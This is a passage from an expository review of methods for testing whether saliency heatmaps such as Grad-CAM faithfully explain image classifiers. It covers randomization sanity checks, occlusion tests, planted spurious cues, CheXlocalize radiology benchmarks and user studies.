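Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the summary suggests. Measured by SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. This may reflect SSIM more than Grad-CAM, since smooth blobs tend to look alike when compared patch by patch, but it shows that whether a method passes can depend on the similarity measure used.

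### Why an edge detector can pass for an explanation

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. It uses no classifier or training data, yet Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some heatmaps, especially those of Guided Backpropagation. A bird's outline coincides with the parts that ought to matter for "bird", so a viewer can easily mistake it for an explanation of the classifier's decision.

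Adebayo and colleagues worked out how edges get into a heatmap for a very simple network, which slides one 3 × 3 filter across a greyscale image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Each position of the filter is on if its result is positive and off otherwise. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nine positions covering that pixel are on. In a uniform area, all nine are in the same state, so every pixel there has the same gradient. At an edge, some are on and others off, so the gradient differs and the edge appears in the map. This happens with random weights as well as trained ones. They suggest, without proving it, that something similar happens in deep networks.

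Such a map is useless to a developer who wants to know whether a classifier uses the lungs or a hospital's mark on an X-ray, because it outlines both in either case. But a resemblance to edges doesn't prove that a method ignores the model. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduced a method whose maps also look like an edge detector's output, and tested it on 100 ImageNet photographs. When all the model's weights were randomized, the new maps had a correlation of only 0.28 with the originals, and the highlighted regions hardly overlapped.

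### What passing the tests is worth

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the two tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative for the task at hand. A program that drew new random noise each time would pass, because no two of its maps would be alike. Although the tests can catch a map that ignores the model, they can miss one that depends on the model but misrepresents it. Grad-CAM passes the tests, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that it highlights a part of the picture that their network could not use.

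Failing such a test may not be conclusive either. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a method can fail because of the images chosen. An MNIST image contains only a white digit on a black background, so even an untrained network can respond only to the digit. Correct maps for the untrained and trained networks would therefore look similar. The same may happen with ImageNet photographs, many of which show a single object in the centre.

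Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which trained and untrained networks should use different parts of the picture. In one task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy. In another, they put two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a particular group of classes. It reached about 77% accuracy. In the examples they show, Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both marked whichever object the network had learned to use, and the maps of untrained networks looked different.

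Guided Backpropagation maps therefore do depend on the model in some cases. But Yona and Greenfeld judged these maps by eye, and on an ordinary photograph with one main object, the map still looks much the same for a trained network and one with random weights. Ordinary photographs are what a developer usually has to inspect. Yona and Greenfeld conclude instead that the test is too weak to separate the available methods once the tasks are well designed.

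### Objections to the scrambling and the scoring

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from two kinds of test that contradict each other. Guided Backpropagation does worse than plain gradients when researchers scramble the network's weights. But when Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each method ranked highest in 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the regions highlighted by Guided Backpropagation mattered more to the network's output than those highlighted by plain gradients or Integrated Gradients.

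They offer two explanations, the first of which is noise. SSIM includes the covariance between two maps, which is close to zero if the maps are random and unrelated, so a noisy method scores very well whether or not it depends on the weights. Plain gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, so part of their success in the test may reflect how grainy their maps are.

The second explanation concerns the order in which researchers scramble the layers. When they scramble only the top layers, the lower layers still work as trained. If those lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should give the lake low importance both before and after the scrambling.

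Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues prove an upper bound on the chance that a group of weak activations contributes more than a group of strong ones to a neuron with random weights, given that the strong group's contribution is positive. The bound is about 6% if the groups are the same size and every strong activation is at least five times as large as any weak one. Bright regions of the last intact feature maps will therefore usually stay bright in the heatmap.

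Some networks' outputs barely change when a layer is scrambled. ResNets have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer and add them back afterwards. Binder and colleagues scrambled single layers in a ResNet-34 and found that the class scores before and after were clearly correlated. A faithful heatmap should then also stay similar, so a method could only do better on a test that rewards change by becoming less faithful.

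Neither explanation fully resolves the concern about Guided Backpropagation. Its maps hardly changed even when researchers scrambled every layer, and the argument about intact lower layers doesn't apply in that case. Binder and colleagues also accept that changing a model's weights should change its explanations. They object to using the similarity scores to rank methods, and would keep the test only to check whether scrambling affects the maps at all.

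### Revised and recent versions of the test

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two changes to the original test, and both gave more reliable results. One averages over repeated samples to reduce the effect of noise in the maps. The other scrambles the whole network at once, which avoids the problem of scrambling order, and measures how much more complex the map becomes instead of comparing it with the original map. A longer paper, *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), keeps the original test's principle and identifies the order of scrambling and the choice of similarity measure as the parts that need fixing.

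The choice of similarity measure can change whether a heatmap seems to depend on the model's weights. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compares a vision transformer's built-in heatmaps before and after fully scrambling the weights. The hottest tenth of the patches overlapped by 11%, when chance alone would give 10%, and the rank correlation between patches was negative. Yet the maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, close to the maximum of 1, which on its own would suggest that the map ignores the weights. Smooth maps with only positive values have a high cosine similarity almost regardless of where their peaks are.

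*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) applied the tests to three networks that find and label objects in photographs, and concluded that the outcome depended more on the network than on the heatmap method. On EfficientDet-D0, Guided Backpropagation did as well as the other methods. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients at the steps where a network sets negative activations to zero. EfficientDet-D0 doesn't have these steps, so the method works much like plain gradients there. On Faster R-CNN, scrambling produced checkerboard patterns that raised SSIM even though the maps had changed.

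*FedXCrop* (2026) ran the test on a network that recognises crop diseases, using 40 images from four apple classes. It compared Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image. The table gives the average rank correlation with the trained network's map.

| Layers scrambled so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
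| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, since its maps remained so similar in the first two rows. Binder and colleagues' argument suggests a milder reading, in which some similarity was to be expected because most of the network was still intact at that stage. The two methods also differed little after complete scrambling. Grad-CAM's 0.39 in the first row has a similar explanation. Scrambling the classifier changes the weights Grad-CAM gives to the feature maps but not the feature maps themselves.

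*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduced a method called SplitLRP and scrambled the last three layers of VGG-16, which turn the detected features into class scores. The rank correlation between the maps from before and after scrambling was about 1.00. The maps may well show what the convolutional layers detected, since those layers were intact. But a map that stays the same when the layers that compute the class scores are scrambled can hardly explain why the network predicted one class rather than another.

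Heatmaps can also look alike when the computations behind them differ. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the routes by which a method traces a score back through a trained network with those in a scrambled one, and measures how far they differ. This measure could distinguish the two networks even where their heatmaps remained similar. Some information about the model may therefore be lost only at the last step, when the method reduces the routes to one value per pixel.

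The evidence so far indicates that Grad-CAM's maps depend on the trained weights. The test also gives good reason not to use Guided Backpropagation or Guided Grad-CAM for finding faults on ordinary photographs, but it gives no reason to prefer a method just because its maps changed more.

### Hiding parts of the image

A second kind of test alters the image instead of the model. If the regions that a heatmap marks matter, hiding them should lower the class score. Selvaraju and colleagues made occlusion maps by covering patches of a photograph one at a time and recording how much the score changed. The rank correlation between occlusion maps and heatmaps, averaged over 2,510 photographs from the standard PASCAL VOC 2007 collection, was 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM.

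Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than earlier methods. The comparison supports this, but all three correlations are low. Even the highest, 0.261, means that one ranking of the regions accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the other. The fine detail in Guided Grad-CAM barely raised its score above plain Grad-CAM's, although a test with whole patches may be too coarse to show the benefit of such detail. Guided Grad-CAM scored highest here, but it is one of the two methods that failed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the weights.

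Later studies often use the deletion test or its reverse, the insertion test, which starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the hottest regions first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a map as faithful if the score rises quickly as these regions are restored.

In these tests, a grey square over a dog's face removes the face but also adds a sharp-edged shape that the network probably never saw in training. If the score for "boxer" falls, the cause may be the missing face or the network's poor response to a strange picture. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that these two causes are hard to separate. A map could therefore do well by marking the places where a grey square lowers the score most, even if the network made little use of them in the original photograph.

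Binder and colleagues tried to make the altered images less strange by replacing patches with blurred copies, which keep the colours and remove the texture. They acknowledge that these images are still partly implausible and that hiding patches in a different way would give different measurements. The choice of replacement may matter less when the aim is only to compare heatmap methods. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods by blacking out pixels and found the same trends when they used blur, random noise and other replacements.

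Another remedy is to retrain the network. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes a test, introduced by Hooker and colleagues, in which researchers remove the highest-ranked pixels from all the training images and train new classifiers on what is left. If the removed pixels were important, the new classifiers should be much less accurate. Because they were trained on altered images, their errors are unlikely to come from the images looking unfamiliar. But they are not the network that the heatmaps were meant to explain. If the original network recognised cats by their ears and a new one learns to use their tails, accuracy may hardly fall, even though the heatmaps correctly highlighted the ears.

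### The same map for different classes

Hiding regions also does not show whether a map is specific to one class. Selvaraju and colleagues noted that Guided Backpropagation gives nearly identical maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" in the same photograph, and presented Grad-CAM as the solution. The two animals are in different places in that photograph. Classifiers more often give similar scores to two labels for the same object, such as two breeds of terrier, and Grad-CAM does much worse at separating those.

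Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, measured this on four networks trained on ImageNet. They sampled 1,000 photographs per network and kept those it classified correctly. For each photograph, they drew one heatmap for the network's first choice and another for its second, then calculated what share of the hottest 5% of pixels the two maps had in common. They tested only whether the median overlap was below 50%, a far more lenient standard than the overlap of about 5% expected from two unrelated maps. The table gives the p-values, where a value under 0.05 means the method met this standard.

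| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.02 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

Grad-CAM met the standard on only one of the four networks. In a one-sided test like this, a p-value near 1 means that the overlaps were clearly above 50%, not just that the data were inconclusive. So on ResNet-50 and VGG-19, Grad-CAM typically marked mostly the same pixels for both classes.

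Grad-CAM's success on DenseNet-201 depended on the layer. Williamson and colleagues first used the last convolutional layer, in which fewer than 20 feature maps were active for a typical class. When they switched to the final normalisation layer, just before the network averages its feature maps, Grad-CAM's p-value went from below 0.0001 to 1. This network's last convolutional layer produces only a small part of the feature maps that reach the classifier, so the heatmaps from that layer, though more distinct, left out most of the evidence.

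Faithful maps for two classes can overlap heavily. If a network recognises two breeds of terrier mainly by the shape of the head, the head raises both scores, and a faithful map for either breed will mark it. The mistake is to read the map as a reason for choosing one breed over the other. Similarly, a doctor undecided between two diagnoses learns little from two maps that highlight the same patch of lung.

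CASE, the method that Williamson and colleagues propose, tries to answer the comparative question directly. For each class it finds the three classes with which the network most often confuses it, and averages their gradients. It then removes from the gradient of the chosen class everything that points in the same direction as this average:

γ′ = γ − (⟨γ, m⟩ / ‖m‖²) m

Here γ is the gradient of the chosen class, m is the average gradient of the three rivals, and ⟨γ, m⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. CASE builds its heatmap from γ′. The heatmap for "tiger shark" is meant to leave out what all sharks have in common and show what distinguishes tiger sharks.

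When Williamson and colleagues hid the hottest 5% of pixels, CASE's more specific maps performed about the same as Grad-CAM's. On ResNet-50, the network's confidence fell by 0.141 with CASE and by 0.136 with Grad-CAM, and the difference was not significant on any of the four networks. Elisha and colleagues explain that deletion and insertion tests don't measure how specific a map is to one class, because they track only that class's score. Hiding a dog's head lowers the score whether or not the head distinguishes one breed from another. They propose tracking the gap between the probabilities of two classes while hiding regions, so that a map gets credit only for regions that separate the two.

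### Heatmaps that someone has manipulated

Someone can also deliberately change a heatmap without changing the prediction. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in 2017 that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can produce a very different heatmap while the network still predicts the same class. Dombrowski and colleagues later made heatmaps resemble a pattern they chose while barely changing the image's appearance or the network's output. Heo and colleagues altered the network instead of the images, which made its heatmaps, including those from Grad-CAM, misleading for images in general while its accuracy stayed nearly the same.

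These attacks change the heatmap without changing the prediction, whereas the noise in the airliner example did the reverse. So if one stays the same, that is no evidence that the other does.

Making the network smoother offers some protection against altered images. Standard networks set negative activations to zero, which puts a sharp bend in the function, and the gradient can jump there. *Playing the Network Backward* describes a defence by Dombrowski and colleagues that replaces the bend with a smooth curve called Softplus. Kokhlikyan and colleagues made similar replacements for a different purpose and found that heatmaps became more reliable by one measure of faithfulness. Smoothing doesn't help an auditor who receives a finished classifier from a company that wants its heatmaps to look good. The company could train the network to produce sensible maps while still relying on a spurious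 cue, and the auditor would have to test the predictions to find out.

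## Tests with known faults and expert-marked regions

Heatmaps can reveal a spurious cue when nobody is trying to hide it. The most persuasive evidence for heatmaps comes from faults that researchers noticed in them and then confirmed by other means.

### Faults that heatmaps exposed

Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 pictures for each class from a popular image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the same search engine but was only 82% accurate on the test pictures. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

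These percentages explain why the network seemed accurate on pictures from the search engine. A rule that called every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would have been right for 85.5% of the training pictures. In a set with equal numbers of men and women in each job, the same rule would be right only half the time.

Selvaraju and colleagues then added female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures, kept the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained the network. It reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set. For one doctor whom the old network had misclassified as a nurse, the new network's map marked the white coat and stethoscope. Both networks classified one of the nurses correctly, but the old one had used her face and the new one used her short sleeves.

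The heatmaps showed only that faces mattered. The researchers had to work out that the network was using faces to tell men from women, which they could check by counting the men and women in the pictures. The case also doesn't show that heatmaps were necessary, because looking through the misclassified pictures might well have suggested the same explanation.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a previously unnoticed cue in the 9,963 photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a small text tag in the lower left corner naming their source. The study compared a neural network with an older kind of classifier based on Fisher vectors, using heatmaps made by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the whole class score among the pixels. Both classifiers recognised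 horses very accurately, but the network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the corner where the tag appeared.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of the pictures, which greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" prediction but hardly affected the network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". This test is convincing because it doesn't depend on the heatmap being faithful. The researchers used the heatmap to choose where to cut, then confirmed the fault from the classifier's predictions.

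Such classifiers are often called "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was reading his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see their faces.

Medical classifiers have learned similar cues. Radiographers often place a small metal "L" or "R" on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. According to *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026), Zech and colleagues found that a pneumonia classifier sometimes relied on these markers. DeGrave and colleagues (2021) showed that some networks trained to detect COVID-19 relied on the same markers, or on bright areas at the edge of the image, instead of signs of disease. A heatmap can easily expose this kind of cue because radiologists know that a marker is not a sign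 of pneumonia.

### Planting a fault

Published examples of heatmaps revealing faults are a biased sample, because researchers rarely write about faults that their heatmaps failed to reveal. Researchers can run a fairer test by planting a fault, because they then record the failures too.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. They pasted every bird onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network sorted empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds. The team drew heatmaps with 15 methods, including plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME, SHAP and Guided Backpropagation, but not Grad-CAM.

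They compared each map with two ideal maps using SSIM, which gives identical maps a score of 1. The first ideal map marked the whole background and none of the animal. Thirteen of the methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. The second weighted the background by the method's own heatmap of the empty scene, and all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against it. This comparison is lenient because the ideal map is partly built from the method's own output. One of the two SmoothGrad variants that scored below 0.08 on the first comparison had the highest score on the second. Still, most of the maps put a good deal of heat on the background.

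Heatmaps were much less useful for finding mislabelled training pictures. Adebayo and colleagues swapped the labels of 10% of the birds and dogs and trained the network again. They compared its map of each mislabelled picture with the map from a network trained on the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. A network that has learned to call a particular dog a bird may still base that answer on the dog, so a map that shows only location does not reveal the wrong label.

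Some maps also looked reasonable when the network was unsuited to the images. Adebayo and colleagues gave small pictures of clothing to a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and compared its maps with those of a network trained on clothing. For plain gradients, the structural similarity (SSIM) between the two networks' maps was 0.57, which they would call moderate, but the pixel rankings were almost uncorrelated.

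They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The table gives the median ratings.

| Model | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
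| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With two of the three methods, the testers rated the model that relied on the background two points lower than the sound one. Most of them noticed that its heatmaps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some recommended it anyway. They rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mostly because of its wrong predictions rather than its heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues caution that using dog breeds may have made the wrong predictions easy to spot, and that people might rely less on predictions in a field they don't know. Every tester saw heatmaps, so the experiment cannot show how they would have rated the models without them.

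### When the user does not know what to look for

In these tests, the researchers knew which cue they had planted and drew heatmaps for images that contained it. A developer inspecting a new classifier usually lacks this knowledge. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis without being told that it relies on a hospital's tag.

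They trained networks on hand X-rays, which show a child's stage of development, on knee X-rays, and on photographs of dogs. In each case they added a cue to the training images of one class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, or a blurred background. To check that a network had learned the cue, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes and measured the percentage that switched to the cue's class. They called a network faulty if more than 85% switched, and sound if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

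The study covered four heatmap methods and again left out Grad-CAM. The table gives the SSIM scores for the tag on hand X-rays. The ideal map marks only the tag.

| Comparison | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of a tagged image, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network's map of a tagged image, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
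| Faulty and sound networks' maps of an image without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The methods mark the tag when a network relies on it (top row), but they also tend to mark it when a network ignores it (middle row), so an engineer could reject a sound network. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient maps of the sound network were closer to the ideal map (0.76) than those of the faulty one (0.71).

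The bottom row represents an engineer who inspects only images without tags. With Guided Backpropagation, the faulty network's maps look much like a sound network's, so they don't reveal the fault. The other methods' maps differ more, but this may not help much, because the engineer has no sound network for comparison and grainy gradient maps can differ between two networks for many reasons. The more basic problem is that a faithful map can't mark a tag in an image that doesn't have one.

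The blurred background was harder to detect on every measure, even when the researchers knew about it. Adebayo and colleagues note that Zhou and colleagues had also found heatmaps ineffective for cues that are not plainly visible.

Their second experiment with people had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Only some received a warning about possible spurious cues. One group saw only predictions, and the others also saw one kind of explanation. The only heatmap was SmoothGrad. The other explanations were TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user has defined in advance, and the training images that most influenced the prediction. The table gives the median willingness to recommend the model, on the same scale from 1 to 5.

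| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only TCAV led participants to reject the faulty model, and only when they had been warned. This is correct, since a rating of 3 is not a rejection, but it is a harsh summary of the heatmap results. People who saw only predictions never rated the faulty model below the sound one, whereas people with heatmaps rated it a point lower, with or without a warning. The heatmaps seem to have made people hesitate without giving them enough reason to reject the model.

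*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that some explanations may be effective at revealing an unknown cue. It proposes a way to score any kind of explanation on this ability. Such a score measures whether the explanations contain the information, but a person looking at them may still miss it.

### Why some cues are easier to find

A heatmap shows a location, and the viewer has to work out what the network found there. This is easy for a hospital tag, which sits in a corner away from any anatomy. It is harder for a blurred background, because the heat may spread over all of it, and even a viewer who notices has to guess whether the network is using the blur, the colour or the scenery. Adebayo and colleagues also mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. A scanner can leave traces across the whole image, including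 the bone, so a faithful map might look exactly as a doctor would expect. The doctor and nurse classifier was an intermediate case, because a face is a natural place to look when identifying a person.

Rare cues are also easy to miss. If a fifth of the horse pictures carry a tag, a developer who inspects ten at random has about an 11% chance of seeing no tag. If only 1% carry one, the chance of seeing none is about 60% even after inspecting 50 pictures.

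A developer who already suspects a tag avoids much of this difficulty. They can choose images that contain the tag and draw the map for the class it might indicate, as Adebayo and colleagues recommend. But they can also paste the tag onto other images and see whether the predictions change. That test is more direct, and it also works for blur. Heatmaps would therefore be most valuable for cues that nobody suspects, but they did worst on those cues in these experiments.

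### Summarising many heatmaps

Lapuschkin and colleagues looked for unsuspected cues with SpRAy, a method that sorts thousands of heatmaps into groups of similar ones so that a person has to inspect only a few from each group. For the older classifier's horse pictures, it found four groups. The heat was on the horse and rider in one group and on hurdles and other signs of riding in another. In the other two it was on the source tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other.

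SpRAy also found a fault in the neural network, which had seemed to be the sound one. The network accepts only square images, so a program had filled in the borders of the photographs. In aeroplane photographs this filling was usually plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the filling strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this fault when they checked heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

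Because SpRAy compares heatmaps pixel by pixel, it groups them mainly by where the heat is. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, point out that it would probably sort a watermark that appears in different corners into several groups, and each might be too small to attract attention. They propose Segment Attribution Tables, which group the heat by object instead. Another network divides each image into named segments, such as "mane", "hooves" and "watermark". The program then calculates the average heat in each segment:

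ā_i = (1/Z_i) Σ_x Σ_y M_i(x, y) A(x, y)

Here A(x, y) is the heatmap's value at a pixel, M_i(x, y) is 1 if the pixel belongs to segment i and 0 otherwise, and Z_i is the number of pixels in the segment. Averaging these values over many images gives one row per segment name.

Hinns and Martens tested the method on pictures of horses and zebras, with a watermark in a random corner of zebra pictures. In the resulting table, the watermark's average heat was 0.0135, compared with 0.0051 for the mane and 0.0013 for the hooves. They report that the tables can reveal a watermark that affects only a small part of the data and barely changes the network's accuracy.

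The averaging method affects how high rare cues rank. Suppose the watermark appears in 5 of 100 pictures and the mane in 90. If the program averages only over pictures that contain the segment, the watermark ranks first with the values above. If it counts missing segments as zero, the watermark's average falls to about 0.0007 and the mane's only to about 0.0046, so the watermark drops far down the table. Hinns and Martens offer both versions because the first can also rank a segment highly when it appears only once or twice.

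They also used photographs of people doing things such as climbing, diving and fishing. Nearly every training picture of an action had the same kind of setting, such as a rock wall for climbing. They compared a network trained on these pictures with one also trained on pictures of the actions in other settings. The second network's heatmaps gave more weight to the person for all three actions presented, but the person came first in only one of the six tables.

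A summary of heatmaps cannot be more faithful than the heatmaps themselves. Hinns and Martens used Deep Taylor decomposition with VGG-16 on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and found that the network recognised chihuahuas mainly by their eyes and other parts of the face. But Adebayo and colleagues had found in a 2020 study that Deep Taylor maps hardly changed when they scrambled the top layers of a VGG-16. Hinns and Martens found wide agreement among six heatmap methods, but they warn that this can be misleading because the rankings also depend on how often the program detects each segment.

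The tables also depend on the list of segments. For the chihuahuas, ChatGPT proposed twelve parts likely to matter and the researchers edited the list, so a cue that neither thought of would have had no row of its own. The segmenting network can instead choose the segments itself, which helps with unexpected objects but not with blur or scanner traces, because these are not objects.

### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines

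Instead of using artificial planted cues, many medical studies test whether a heatmap marks the disease on a real scan. The best-known benchmark is CheXlocalize, in which radiologists outlined ten findings on chest X-rays, including fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and implanted devices. Its test set has 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew their own to measure how closely radiologists agree.

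The benchmark uses two scores, overlap and hit rate. To measure overlap, a program turns the heatmap into an outline by keeping only the hotter pixels, then divides the area inside both this outline and the reference outline by the area inside either. If a diseased region covers 100 squares and a heatmap marks 300, including 80 of the diseased ones, the overlap is 80/320, or 0.25. The hit rate is less strict and measures the share of X-rays in which the hottest pixel lies inside the reference outline.

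The CheXlocalize team tested seven heatmap methods. Grad-CAM did best overall, but all seven were worse than the radiologists at locating findings, as *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* also reports. Averaged over the ten findings, Grad-CAM's overlap was 24% below the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29% below. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76% for overlap and 66% for hits. However, Grad-CAM beat the radiologists on overlap for two findings, both of which make part of a lung look denser. The radiologists' outlines also differed, and their best average overlap with the reference, for an enlarged heart, was only 0.72.

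Grad-CAM did worse when the abnormality was small, elongated or irregular. Its coarse grid probably explains much of this. When a 14 × 14 map is stretched over an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each cell is about 140 pixels wide, which can be enough to contain a small lesion. The overlap was better when the network was more confident, but only weakly (rank correlation 0.285 over all findings).

A doctor can't infer from a classifier's accuracy that its heatmaps will mark the right place. Implanted devices such as pacemakers and tubes were among the findings the network classified most accurately, yet its heatmaps for them had an average overlap of 0.16 and a hit rate of 0.36. The main comparison covered only X-rays that showed the finding, so it didn't test heatmaps for false alarms, which a doctor would most need to recognise.

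Other medical tests have had similar or worse results. *In-Depth Evaluation* describes a study by Arun and colleagues (2021), who applied eight heatmap methods to X-rays of pneumonia and pneumothorax (air around the lung). They concluded that heatmaps need more scrutiny before anyone uses them in medical imaging. Three-dimensional scans appear to be even harder. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none highlighted the lesion's core.

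### A bad map or a bad model

These scores measure plausibility, so a low score can have more than one cause, and a high score does not rule out a fault. The table shows four simplified cases for an X-ray with pneumonia and a side marker in the corner.

| What the model uses | What the heatmap marks | Localization score | Is the heatmap faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased lung | Diseased lung | High | Yes |
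| Diseased lung | Marker | Low | No |
| Marker | Marker | Low | Yes |
| Marker | Diseased lung | High | No |

A hospital that saw only the scores might reject a good classifier because its heatmaps were misleading, or approve one that relies on side markers because its heatmaps looked medically sensible. Wienholt and colleagues make the same point about high scores, and call a heatmap method poor if it outlines the disease correctly when the network actually relied on something else. Planted cues avoid this ambiguity because researchers can add or remove the cue to check whether the model uses it.

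Building a model whose heatmap is faithful by design is another way to separate the two causes. Wienholt and colleagues cut each chest X-ray into 64 square patches, let the same network score every patch without seeing the others, and average the results:

Z_c = (1/64) Σ_i z_i,c

Here z_i,c is the score of patch i for finding c, and Z_c is the score of the whole X-ray. The heatmap displays the patch scores. As with CAM, the average of the map is the class score, but each value depends only on the pixels in its own patch. The map therefore divides the score among regions of the X-ray itself, not just among the cells of a late layer.

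The restriction barely reduced accuracy. Wienholt and colleagues measured how well each network ranked X-rays with a finding above those without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The patch network scored 0.907, and an ordinary network of the same type scored 0.908. On CheXlocalize, the patch network's average hit rate was 0.485, compared with 0.376 for Grad-CAM on the ordinary network. The two networks may use different parts of the X-ray, so the lower hit rate doesn't prove that Grad-CAM misrepresented the ordinary network.

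The patch network's hottest point fell outside the radiologists' outline more than half the time. Because its map comes directly from the scores that make up the prediction, most of those misses are probably not heatmap errors. They suggest that an accurate classifier often finds its strongest evidence outside the area a radiologist would outline. The score alone does not distinguish whether that evidence is a legitimate sign of disease or another side marker.

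## Experiments on whether heatmaps help people understand and compare models

Selvaraju and colleagues claim that Grad-CAM helps untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one, even when both make the same predictions. They base this claim on an experiment with 54 online workers.

### Choosing between two networks

The two networks were VGG-16 and an older design, AlexNet, both trained further on PASCAL VOC 2007. VGG-16 was the better classifier, with a mean average precision of 79.09 against 69.20 for AlexNet. This score measures how well a network ranks pictures that contain an object above those that don't. For each photograph, workers saw the name of the object and one map from each network, and rated which network seemed more reliable. Ratings ran from +2 (VGG-16 clearly more reliable) to −2 (AlexNet clearly more reliable), with 0 meaning the two were equal. Selvaraju and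 colleagues report an average rating of 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation.

The experiment used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, and varied which network came first. Workers without maps would therefore have had no basis for choosing between the networks, and their average would presumably have been close to 0. So although the experiment had no such group, something in the maps must have helped workers distinguish VGG-16 from the other network. Without that group, however, the experiment can't show whether maps add anything to the evidence that engineers normally use to choose a network, such as its accuracy on test images or a list of its mistakes.

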